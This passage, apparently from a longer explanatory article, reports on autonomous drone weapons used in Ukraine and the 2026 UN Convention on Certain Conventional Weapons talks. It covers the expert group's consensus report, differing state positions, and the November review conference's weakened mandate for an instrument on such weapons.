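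Some people who build and use these weapons are also uneasy. "I think we created the monster," said Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA, who considers the work necessary for Ukraine's defence. A Bumblebee test pilot wanted a human to make the final judgement. Eric Schmidt, whose venture supplies the Bumblebee, has said that a weapon that made the decision on its own would be terrible, but also that Russia and China do not share the American doctrine of human oversight.

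That doctrine is imprecise. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review autonomous systems that are in development or awaiting deployment. Chivers pointed out that the directive does not make clear which levels are appropriate. An officer who studies a field for an hour before authorising a kill box may exercise more judgement than an operator who approves eight targets in two minutes, but only the operator has seen each target. The directive does not settle whether either has exercised enough judgement.

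### What the United Nations experts agreed

States have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that adds a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Its expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's draft from the previous December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to 日本時事新聞, the final report leaves out cases in which the person who plans or carries out an attack chooses both the specific target and the timing.

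Under that wording, Pasika falls outside the definition, and so, probably, do the Underdog and the Bumblebee, because a pilot chooses the object and starts the attack. Swarmer's kill box falls within it. Seek and hit is borderline because a person marks the target, but the software chooses which bomber attacks and when it drops its bombs. Whether it meets the definition depends on whether "timing" means when the attack is ordered or when the bombs are released.

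For weapons that meet the definition, the agreed measures include a responsible chain of human command and suitable limits on target types, duration and area. States should also make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. A kill box already limits the area. But "where feasible" could allow a drone that nobody can recall once jamming has cut its link.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants much stricter rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature. Software could then select a tank, but not soldiers in a trench, nor a warehouse that became a target only because soldiers had moved in. A kill box over an occupied trench would be illegal if the drones aimed at the soldiers in it.

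Governments disagreed about the September report even after adopting it. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose what form it took, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

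### The November review conference

Those negotiations did not begin. The review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, endorsed the experts' report and told the group to keep working until 2028.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States' proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
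| Decision adopted | An instrument with its legal status left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The decision is a small step forward. The group's earlier mandate called only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group must now write the instrument itself, and will also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the wording grew weaker on the final night. In the text at about two o'clock, the group was still to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting, but the adopted decision does not contain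 the word "negotiate".

Because the conference works by consensus, one state can block a decision that nearly all the others support. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a majority is enough, 163 states had voted in October to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

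Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). However, a protocol binds only the states that join it. If Ukraine joined one and Russia did not, the new rules would restrict only Ukraine in this war, which would make them hard to reconcile with Fedorov's argument. The expert group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.
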